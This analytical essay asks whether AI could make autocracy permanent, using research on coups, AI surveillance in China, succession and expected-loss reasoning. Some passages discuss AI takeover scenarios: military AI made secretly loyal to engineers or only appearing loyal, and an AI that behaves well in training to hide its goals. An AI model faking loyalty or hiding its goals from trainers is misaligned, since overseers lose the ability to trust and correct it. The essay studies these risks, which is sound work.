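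New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. Nord and colleagues' 2024 paper opens with Zambia, where Hakainde Hichilema unexpectedly defeated an increasingly autocratic president in 2021. Hichilema had been imprisoned under the previous government, yet his own government restricted opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. According to Nord and colleagues' 2026 report, Zambia had narrowly fallen back into autocracy by 2025, although it still qualified as a U-turn under V-Dem's rules.

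A five-year test can miss later successes. Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of failure. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, then tried to install the former strongman Mahinda Rajapaksa as prime minister in 2018. Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election, but mass protests drove him out in 2022. By 2025, Sri Lanka had the highest democracy score in its history.

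The dispute matters less to the question of permanence than it first seems. Bianchi and colleagues think that many U-turns may simply reflect political volatility. A country that keeps moving between weak democracy and mild autocracy is not stuck in either, so its relapses are not evidence that autocracy is permanent. They are still a serious problem for its people, and each one would give another ruler the chance to use AI to make the next autocracy last.

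### Regimes that have had time to settle

Studies of U-turns provide little evidence about the kind of regime in premise 4. An average U-turn lasts eight or nine years from start to finish, and the new order has often barely taken hold before it falls. In the recent period, two thirds of U-turns began in democracies, so the people who reversed the decline could often still use parties, courts and newspapers that predated it.

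The five-year rule also keeps most older autocracies out of the 102 cases, even some that made impressive returns to democracy. Argentina's military government of 1966 to 1973 counts as part of a U-turn because democratization began five years after the decline ended, but the more repressive one of 1976 to 1983 does not because the gap was six years. Spain's return to democracy misses the limit by decades. The most entrenched regimes, such as North Korea's, cannot have a U-turn because they have almost no democracy left to lose.

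The exclusions also affect a warning in the policy brief. According to V-Dem, no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has returned to its earlier level after declining for more than ten years. V-Dem calls reversal by then "close to impossible". That may be right about whether a particular democracy returns soon after it fell, but it would be wrong as a general rule about autocracies. Portugal's dictatorship lasted 48 years and Taiwan's martial law 38, and both countries are now democracies.

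Long-standing autocracies can still open up. V-Dem lists eight countries that are becoming more democratic without having recently become less so. Five of them began as autocracies and are now democracies. But the five are small countries such as Fiji and the Seychelles, and all eight together have only about 40 million people.

The 2026 report also gives a success rate of 70% for autocracies that start to democratize, based on seven of the ten countries now in the process having become democracies. An attempt counts only after the country's score has risen substantially, so the rate leaves out protests that police quickly crushed and reforms that a ruler cancelled. The rate is even less informative about autocracies where nobody has been able to try.

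### Help from outside

Every autocracy in these records existed alongside other governments. The influence of those governments is easiest to see in the 1940s, when the number of countries going through a U-turn peaked at 13. Many were European countries that Nazi Germany or its allies had occupied, and they became democracies again after Allied armies liberated them. Nord and colleagues count Denmark and the Netherlands among the recoveries. If Germany had ruled the whole world, the people of these countries could not have counted on foreign armies to liberate them.

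Other states can help end an autocracy without invading. In the 1990s, foreign governments put diplomatic pressure on autocrats and paid for election monitors and civic groups. Bianchi and colleagues cite an estimate that such support exceeded $10 billion a year by 2015, and say it has since fallen substantially. A freer country next door also gives exiles somewhere to organize and lets people see that they could live differently.

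But foreign governments also keep autocrats in power. Nord and colleagues suggest that fewer democratic declines turned around during the Cold War partly because outside powers supported authoritarian rulers. Today, Russia and China offer aid and political backing to governments that would once have depended on Western donors. A country's chance of escaping autocracy therefore depends partly on how many powerful countries are democracies.

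According to Nord and colleagues' 2026 report, 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

The 74% figure depends heavily on where V-Dem draws the line between democracy and autocracy. India alone accounts for about 18 percentage points, and most of the 6 billion people live in countries that still hold multiparty elections, however unfair. Only 28% of humanity lives in what V-Dem calls closed autocracies. No regime, past or present, has come close to ruling the whole world, so all the historical evidence on how autocracies fall comes from ones that had neighbours and rivals.

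### The people who carried out the orders

Every autocracy so far has also depended on human soldiers and officials. In Moscow, Tehran and Lisbon, the outcome depended on what armed men did when their government needed them. In Madrid, Franco's parliament had to vote for the change. Even a defeated army is made up of people who can surrender. An AI-enforced autocracy would by definition lack this dependence on people, which could affect nearly every way an autocracy can end.

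Human soldiers are not a reliable safeguard. South Korean troops killed many protesters in Gwangju in 1980, seven years before the government gave way. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. His superiors removed him, and the army went in under other officers. The Chinese government could not have replaced the whole army if the soldiers had refused too.

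## Which ways out of autocracy AI could close

A government with enough military robots could replace an entire army that refused its orders. Premise 4 is that AI would also close all or nearly all of the other ways out of autocracy. Those worked for different reasons, so AI would have to close each one in a different way, and the evidence that it could is much better for some than for others.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

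Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize a country with AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The same technology would help a sitting ruler. A dictator has to keep earning the loyalty of soldiers and officials, but developers could train AI to be loyal to one person from the start.

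In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why human armies can abandon a government suddenly. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that they have already won and count on nobody contradicting them. Even a tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do nothing. A regime that looks solid can fall within a day, as Portugal's did, once soldiers expect their comrades to desert it. Robots trained to obey one person would not change sides just because they expected others to.

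A ruler might not have to automate the whole army to defeat a coup or a revolt. If the human soldiers stayed in their barracks, a loyal automated tenth could be enough. AI could also replace officials who delay orders or leak them to the press. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect cheap AI labour to change that, for example by making it easy to enforce minor laws only against opponents.

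AI could probably close this route more completely than any other, but the case for this still rests almost entirely on argument, because no government has yet replaced its soldiers with robots. Davidson thinks current American law might allow military robots to take orders from the president alone, though he believes this would go against the Constitution's intent. A war scare could also push a country to deploy such robots before deciding whom they should obey.

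### Revolt

A revolt is most likely to succeed when the crowd is too large for the police to arrest everyone and soldiers stand aside, as they did in Iran. Without robot soldiers, AI could close this route only by finding the organisers before a crowd forms or by making people too afraid to join one.

The most careful evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps local police prevent unrest. They used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

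A simple comparison of places with more and less AI would mislead, because police buy more of it after unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in China. They asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in areas where the police had already bought more AI. The table gives their main results. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.)

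| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Local unrest rises by one standard deviation | Police purchases of facial-recognition AI rise by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter |
| Police have one standard deviation more AI | Weather that favours protest has about a quarter less effect |
| Police have more AI and more high-resolution cameras | The weather's effect falls by about half |
| Police have more cameras, without counting AI | No clear reduction in unrest |
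| Other local agencies have more AI | No clear reduction in unrest |

The last row suggests that police use of AI caused the reduction, since otherwise any technically advanced local government should have seen the same reduction. But its size is uncertain, because the standard error on the main estimate is large enough that the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half.

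Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI was therefore already replacing some of the people who might refuse orders, although somebody still had to act on its results.

According to the study, which covers local unrest and an older kind of AI, China's political stability does not yet come mainly from AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite widespread camera surveillance, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance may work better against a local dispute than against a nationwide grievance.

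Newer studies describe more powerful tools but don't measure their effect on unrest. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a Russian system that detects banned material online and monitors people who share it, and Iranian agencies that use language software to estimate public opinion. It also reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The users had asked for promotional material explaining how the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and agents watching protests abroad. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance but does not create authoritarian practices.

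AI might also stop people from wanting to revolt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's list of tools for repression includes propaganda that AI personalizes for each citizen over years. Davidson recalled an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written posts, tailored to the reader, ranked among the most persuasive. But persuading someone in an online debate is much easier than keeping them loyal to a government that has just arrested a member of their family.

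### Succession

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he argues that a regime can last only if its new leaders stay committed. But as long as free countries exist, those leaders have to learn from them or the regime will fall dangerously behind, and what they see abroad weakens their faith in the system. Caplan concludes that technologically, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

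AI could solve the problem of succession by speeding up medical research until rulers no longer aged. It could also make an heir's character less important, because a weak or doubtful heir could rely on AI advisers that still pursued the founder's goals. Caplan has also suggested, in an Econlib post, that a regime might use genetic tests to exclude likely sceptics.

Longer lives alone might not extend dictators' rule by much. Anders Sandberg estimated that if dictators didn't age, their average rule would rise from about 12 years to 16 (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). He fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders, measured how the risk of losing power depends on age, and removed the effect of ageing. Few dictators die at home in bed, he said, because most fall to the ambitious people around them.

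Caplan, by contrast, thinks there is an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his actual death. This implies that Stalin had about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year. Sandberg's average implies an annual risk of about 6%, which would have given Stalin about a 1.5% chance of ruling that long. The estimates may differ partly because Stalin was unusually secure. In Sandberg's model, the risk also falls after a dictator's early years, once the competitors are gone.

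Sandberg's reassuring result depends on insiders remaining a threat, and AI might remove that threat. The first two rows of the table use his averages. The other two assume that insiders account for 5.25 percentage points of the yearly risk and that all other dangers except ageing account for one point. These two figures are invented.

| What AI removes | Yearly risk of losing power | Average rule |
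|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% | 12 years |
| Ageing | 6.3% | 16 years |
| Threats from insiders | 3.1% | 32 years |
| Both | 1% | 100 years |

Ending ageing adds four years to a dictator's rule if insiders are still dangerous, but 68 years if they are not. An estimate based on past dictators is therefore a poor guide to how long a ruler whose guards and ministers are AI would stay in power.

Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible explanations include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power.

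### Strikes and taxes

Rulers have also needed people to work. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society refused to cooperate. Hadshar said in an 80,000 Hours interview that labour gives ordinary people leverage because nobody can take their labour from them. They would lose that leverage if AI could do all economically valuable work.

A ruler could defeat a strike long before that point. Strikers soon need money, so the government only has to keep power, water, food and security running until the strikers give in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, though the robots would also need to become much more capable.

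The closest existing parallel is the "resource curse". Governments that live off oil or minerals depend less on taxing their citizens, and they tend to be less accountable. Revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect. But oil states still need workers, and strikes by Iran's oil workers in 1978 helped bring down its monarchy. An automated economy might have no workers with that power, in which case the danger would be greater than it has been in oil states.

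### Pressure from abroad

Hadshar points out that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies and that the Soviet Union visibly lost a competition with countries run differently. To close this way out, AI would have to make an autocracy strong enough to ignore or defeat its rivals, or at least keep it from falling behind them.

The Chinese study offers some evidence on whether autocracies fall behind freer countries in technology. Two years after AI firms won their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, they were producing about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including more for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In Caplan's dilemma, a closed regime has to choose between control and progress, but in China the government's demand for control paid for some of the progress. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most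 of these products were small advances, so their results don't show that an autocracy could lead the world in AI without learning from freer countries.

Rival governments might also agree to stop competing. Hadshar suggests that AI could permanently enforce a deal between powers, including one that divided the world's resources among several autocracies, but she is unsure whether such a deal will ever be technically possible.

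### From better repression to permanent rule

Even a large improvement in repression would leave a regime far from permanent. By the earlier estimate, about 6% of autocratic regimes have fallen each year. If AI cut that risk by a quarter, as it cut the effect of the weather on unrest in China, the average regime would last 22 years instead of about 17. If AI halved the risk, the average would be 33 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07%, a cut of almost 99%. Applying the result from China to whole regimes favors the case for permanence, since preventing a local protest is much easier than saving a government.

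The forecast therefore depends on AI giving governments abilities they don't yet have, above all the ability to do without human soldiers and workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that the dangers they describe require AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. If AI reaches that level, how often regimes fell in the past will be a poor guide to the future, because nearly all of those regimes depended on people who could stop cooperating.

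Davidson applies the asymmetry claim when he ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, below AI takeover and above biological attacks by terrorists who use AI. He ranks them this way partly because he finds it easier to see how a coup could have permanent effects. Extinction from a bioweapon would be hard to achieve, whereas people who had seized power would try to keep it. He adds that he has not thought about the comparison in depth. He is right about motives, but rulers have always wanted to keep power, so his argument depends on whether AI would enable them to.

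### Rivals inside the regime

A ruler who replaced an army with AI would no longer depend on thousands of soldiers but might still depend on a few engineers, who could make the AI secretly loyal to themselves. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could also take over many military systems at once, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them and they had the same flaws. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly discuss these methods as threats to democracy but note that people could also use them against an autocracy.

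AI might therefore make palace coups more common, at least until rulers no longer need human engineers. These coups would seldom end autocracy. About half of past regime changes replaced one autocracy with another, and here the new ruler would inherit the same obedient army and have even less reason to hold elections. A ruler could also lose power to the AI itself. Davidson says that if the military AI only appeared loyal, the coup would prepare the way for a takeover by misaligned AI.

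### AI that refuses

Developers could build AI that refuses to help a dictator. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to obey the law, dividing control of military robots among several people, and buying the robots from several suppliers. They more tentatively suggest a rule that autonomous weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens.

AI could refuse orders more effectively than human soldiers. A commander can replace a general who won't fire on a crowd with one who will, but if every robot has the same training, they might all refuse together. This safeguard has to be in place before the takeover, because a ruler who already controls the legislature can change the law that the AI obeys, and one who controls the developers can order a new version. Even honest developers would struggle to decide what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis when the courts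 and the president disagree about what is legal.

Safeguards can also work against each other. Hadshar notes that a well-meaning company might secretly build its systems so that it could disable them if a government misused them to seize power. The audits that would stop the company from staging its own coup would also remove this protection.

### Rulers who loosen their grip

A government that could stop any revolt might still be brutal. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but in *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. Most of it was an attempt to turn ordinary people into willing servants, so security would not have made those rulers gentler. A ruler who only wanted to stay in office, however, might let people say what they like once revolt was no longer a threat.

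The governments of South Korea and Taiwan democratized partly because growing opposition made refusing risky. A ruler protected by AI could ignore this pressure, or respond by improving living conditions without holding elections. People might then live comfortably and complain freely but still have no way to change the government, so the society would not have reached the third level of recovery.

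### Rulers who change their minds

Reform from above is the route that AI seems least able to close, unless a ruler deliberately uses AI to prevent it. According to a reader's summary in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan thinks Soviet communism fell because the leaders after Stalin, and finally Gorbachev, lost their nerve. Caplan treats this as a warning, since more ruthless successors might have kept the system going. On this view, one person's decisions can also open up a regime that is still strong enough to survive.

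AI could even make such reforms easier. Gorbachev had to worry about hardliners, while a reformer with a loyal robot army could overrule them. But unless the reformer then gave up control of that army, the new freedom would last only as long as the reformer wanted.

Longer lives may matter more than Sandberg's estimate suggests. Suppose that each new ruler has a 5% chance of being a reformer and that rulers change every 30 years. The chance that at least one has been a reformer passes 50% with the fourteenth ruler, after about 400 years. If the first ruler never dies or loses power, the country gets only one such chance, apart from the possibility that this ruler later has a change of heart. Ending ageing could therefore keep a country unfree for much longer even if it added little to the average dictator's rule.

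### One country or the whole world

Under a worldwide autocracy, exiles would have no freer country to organize in. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving away. Hadshar worries that a single global power would have no competitors to invade or outperform it, so nothing outside would force it to change.

Several autocracies would also give the world more chances of a reformer than a single world regime would. If three independent autocracies each had a 0.1% yearly chance of opening up, the probability that at least one did so within a century would be about 26%. For a single world regime with the same yearly chance, it would be just under 10%. The first country to open up could then help people in the others, while people under a world regime would have no outside country to help them.

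An autocracy in one country could become global if that country had a large enough lead in AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI can do research, a single project might do more work on military technology in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A coup in the leading country, which they think is currently the United States and might later be China, could then give the coup's leaders effective control of the world. The lead would have to last long enough for them to gain that control, and in the meantime rivals could threaten nuclear retaliation, steal the technology or develop their own. If the most advanced countries stay within a few months of each other, a coup in one of them is much less likely to lead to a world government.

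People might also create a world government voluntarily, for protection. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that those who want one to deal with global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for something worse. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate predates modern AI and covers every possible cause. After a plague made with AI, governments might give one authority the power to inspect every laboratory and the only army able to enforce its decisions. A coup inside that authority would then be enough to produce a global autocracy, without any country conquering the others.

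## How much permanence should count when harms are compared

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it ends everything humanity might have gone on to do. Thorstad opens *High risk, low reward* with this comparison, then questions how much should follow from it. Premise 5, that permanent losses deserve extra weight, applies Parfit's reasoning to other ways of losing the future, such as an autocracy that never ends.

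### Expected loss

A simple formula makes the premise easier to test. The expected loss from an event is

p × (D + u × q × V)

where *p* is the probability of the event, *D* is the immediate harm, *u* is the chance that no recovery follows, *V* is the value of the future humanity would otherwise have, and *q* is the share of V lost if there is no recovery. The formula gives permanence no bonus of its own. A permanent loss counts for more only because it can take away a large part of V.

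The numbers in this example are only illustrative, and it leaves out D.

| | Misuse catastrophe | Takeover by AI or an autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (*p*) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of no recovery (*u*) | 1% | 60% |
| Share of the future lost (*q*) | 100% | 100% |
| Expected loss | 0.1% of V | 1.2% of V |

The takeover is a fifth as likely as the misuse catastrophe, but its expected loss is 12 times as large. The two losses would be equal if u for misuse were 12%. The superforecasters' estimates for engineered pandemics imply a u of about 1%, but the biorisk experts' estimates imply about 33%, which would make misuse the larger danger.

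Treating recovery as all or nothing also understates the harm from misuse. In one earlier example, a collapse that people recovered from still removed 45% of the chance of eventual success, because each restart was harder. If one misuse catastrophe in ten caused a collapse like that, the expected loss from misuse would rise from 0.1% of V to 0.55%.

The formula measures how large a danger is, not how much good people can do by working on it. For example, halving the misuse loss would save 0.05% of V, while cutting the takeover loss by a thirtieth would save 0.04%.

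### Deaths now and lives later

D matters most when V is small, and a takeover could have a large D too. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a misaligned takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people alive, with a 25% chance of extinction. Much of that danger comes from the AI's industrial expansion, but sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough for the AI to spare them. The notes call these estimates very speculative, and a commenter put the chance that AI would care even a little at 10–15%.

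To compare D with V, suppose V is a number of future lives, each worth as much as a present one. Suppose also that a misuse catastrophe kills one billion people, a misaligned takeover kills four billion, and the start of an AI-enforced autocracy kills 100 million. The table uses the values of p, u and q from the first example and a probability of 2% for each kind of takeover.

| Future lives at stake | Misuse catastrophe | Misaligned takeover | AI-enforced autocracy |
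|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 80 million | 2 million |
| 1 billion | 101 million | 92 million | 14 million |
| 10 billion | 110 million | 200 million | 122 million |
| 100 billion | 200 million | 1.3 billion | 1.2 billion |

Misaligned takeover ranks as more harmful than misuse above about 1.8 billion future lives, and autocracy does above about 9 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive now. So both can outrank misuse without trillions of future people, at least if q is 100%.

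### Giving the future less weight

For people who give little or no weight to anyone not yet born, V is close to zero. They can reasonably judge a billion deaths worse than a long autocracy, but they don't have to, because autocracy also harms the living. A billion people losing 40 years each is a loss of 40 billion life-years. An autocracy over eight billion people with 40 years left each would do as much harm if it made those years an eighth worse. If misuse is five times as likely, as in the example, the years would have to be five-eighths worse for the expected harms to be equal. That is a lot for a dull surveillance state, though perhaps not for a state like North Korea.

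People alive today may also have more than 40 years at stake. If AI ended ageing for subjects as well as rulers, someone who cared only about people alive today would have a strong reason to fear a regime that lasted for centuries.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mentions neutrality, the view that creating happy people isn't important in itself, as another way to resist the claim that future people are important. Neutrality makes extinction less bad, because people who are never born lose nothing. It does much less to make autocracy less bad, since the people born under it exist and live with the consequences. Someone who holds this view might worry more about permanent tyranny than about extinction.

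A third approach is to discount future harm by a fixed percentage each year. The table shows how this affects the total harm counted for an autocracy that causes the same harm every year forever.

| Discount rate per year | Endless autocracy counts as | Share of the harm in the first century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10% |
| 1% | 100 years | 63% |
| 3% | 33 years | 95% |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, it hardly matters whether an autocracy lasts for a century or forever, and premise 5 has almost no force. But at that rate one death today also outweighs a trillion deaths a thousand years from now, which is very hard to defend if the only difference is the date. A better reason to discount future harms is that there may be nobody alive by then.

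### How large the future is

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but thinks others have greatly overestimated how many to expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because humanity could survive on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad replies that this reduction looks small but is enormous, because to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century alone.

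If the risk is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries, compared with nearly a thousand centuries at 0.1%. Assuming ten billion lives per century, a 20% risk leaves about 40 billion expected future lives. With no risk, there would be 50 quadrillion over 500 million years.

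Population may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe occurs. High-fertility groups might reverse the decline, but Thorstad points out that their birth rates are falling too, and children often don't share their parents' enthusiasm for large families.

These corrections can change what is worth paying for. In one model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century and counted only the programme's protection during this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. Good global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

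Thorstad's argument is therefore a serious challenge to people who would put biosecurity ahead of malaria nets. It affects the ranking of misuse and takeover less, because a smaller V reduces the long-term loss from both. With 20 to 40 billion future lives, misaligned takeover and autocracy would still rank above misuse in the earlier example. However, this depends on q. If autocracy destroyed only 20% of the future's value, it would rank above misuse only if V exceeded 70 billion lives, so Thorstad's figures would put misuse above autocracy.

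V is also an average over futures of very different sizes. Suppose there is a 99% chance that 30 billion people are still to come and a 1% chance of ten trillion. The average is about 130 billion, and most of it comes from the unlikely case. Nobody can rule out that case based on today's birth rates, particularly since Thorstad's projections leave out digital minds.

The low estimates also assume that the danger never passes. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers a "time of perils" that ends. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in 10,000 per century, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth up to 160 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts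 for a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will end the danger soon enough, but sets aside the possibility that AI will, for example by putting civilization under a single power able to manage the risks. That is a large omission here because premise 4 requires something similar. A regime can't last a million years in a world with a 20% risk of extinction every century. If AI makes permanent autocracy feasible, it probably also makes very long futures feasible, so V is likely to be large in just those cases where autocracy could be permanent.

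### A permanent future may not be a bad one

If q is small, the loss is small even when V is large and u is close to 100%. The value of q therefore needs separate justification, even for extinction.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill points out that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually develop intelligence and rebuild civilization, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Even if that never happened, MacAskill thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. Using 50% for both, the chance that nobody replaces humanity is 25%. If the replacements would be as good as human civilization on average, q for extinction is also 25%, and preventing it is worth 75% less than it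 first seems. If a mirror-life catastrophe killed other mammals too, q would be about 50%, because only aliens could then replace humanity.

A misaligned takeover would probably leave an AI civilization behind. MacAskill concludes that people who think any civilization is better than none, but that nobody can predict which kinds will be better, have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. On their view, q for a takeover is zero, and misuse causes the larger long-term loss.

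Few people are likely to be that indifferent. If q for the misuse catastrophe is 25% in the first example, its expected loss falls to 0.025% of V. A takeover then does more harm unless the AI civilization is worth at least 98% as much as a human one. MacAskill argues that anyone prepared to judge an AI civilization worse than ours has no strong reason to refuse to judge between human futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

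The q of a dictatorship depends on the dictator. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that a permanent global dictator could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best. Forethought doubts one argument for expecting a fairly good society, which is that a person can spend only so much on personal comfort, so a dictator with a galaxy's resources and even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything on doing good. Some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible or collecting things, have no natural limit. A dictator might also have strong but mistaken ideals and fill the universe with temples to a favourite god, or might deliberately avoid learning what is right.

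It could also be much worse than an empty universe, in which case q is above 100%. MacAskill thinks people likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He first compares the average AI with the average person, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers mostly reward AI systems for being helpful and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members.

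But average people and average AI systems don't seize power. If an AI does, something in its training has failed, and Davidson accepts that this makes its values look worse. However, developers try both to give an AI good values and to make it accept correction and leave power with people. An AI could want good things for the world and still take control of it, so a takeover is strong evidence that developers failed at the second task but only moderate evidence that they failed at the first.

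People who seize power are also worse than average, and people vary enormously. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI to be vengeful or cruel for its own sake. An AI capable of taking over would be less likely than a human ruler to make disastrous mistakes, although a ruler who listened to AI advisers could avoid them too. But Davidson notes that ruthless people often hurt others to get ahead, which a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less reason to do.

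Davidson's main reservation is that a growing share of future AI training may consist of automatically scored tasks such as programming. This training could give an AI drives such as making constant progress, keeping code tidy and avoiding running late. An AI that ran the universe according to those drives might produce almost nothing that people value.

Several LessWrong commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* made this point more strongly, arguing that Davidson is right only if alignment turns out to be easy. They reasoned that a capable AI with almost any goal would behave well during training to get through it, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it wanted. Another commenter noted that AI systems often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and saw no reason to expect those goals to make sense to humans.

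The same commenter thought an AI takeover much more likely to cause extinction, since hardly any competent human wants extinction. The commenter argued that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want others to cower. Another commenter replied that no human has yet had the power to do without everyone else, and that a ruler like Hitler might kill more than 95% of humanity and find AI companions just as satisfying. The first commenter answered that even this would be very different from extinction, because things can change as long as some humans are alive.

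That last answer is about u, while most of Davidson's argument is about q, so both can be right. Suppose an AI takeover has a 60% chance of being permanent and would destroy 80% of the future's value, V. Once it has happened, the expected loss is 48% of V. If a human takeover has only a 40% chance of being permanent, it would have to destroy 120% of V to be as bad, which means leaving a future worse than nothing. A sadistic ruler could do that, but the average dictator probably would not. Distance might also limit the harm. One commenter thought that a cruel ruler would mostly hurt people nearby and have few strong wishes about other galaxies, though another expected such a ruler to seize those galaxies' resources and leave nothing for anyone else.

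Davidson's argument seems strongest against the assumption that a human ruler must be better just because they are human. It is much weaker as a general ranking, because it relies on the good behavior of AI systems that had no chance of taking over. It is consistent with Davidson's view elsewhere that AI takeover is the more important problem, since a less harmful event can matter more if it is more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* similarly puts AI takeover first but still counts power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, despite great uncertainty about its scale.

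### Accepting one danger to prevent another

The value of q matters most when preventing a misuse catastrophe would make autocracy more likely. Forethought imagines a future in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse forever. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would choose the government, because a future that is 5% worse falls far short of one. By the formula, the government would save 1% of V but lose 5%.

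The two options would be equal if the risk of extinction were 5%, which is higher than Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If other civilizations might replace humanity, the risk would have to be higher still.

Changing u could reverse the result. If there were a 90% chance that the government would loosen its control within a few decades, the expected loss would fall from 5% of V to about 0.5%, and the government would be worth having. Forethought suggests improving those odds by writing major international laws that lapse unless countries vote to renew them.
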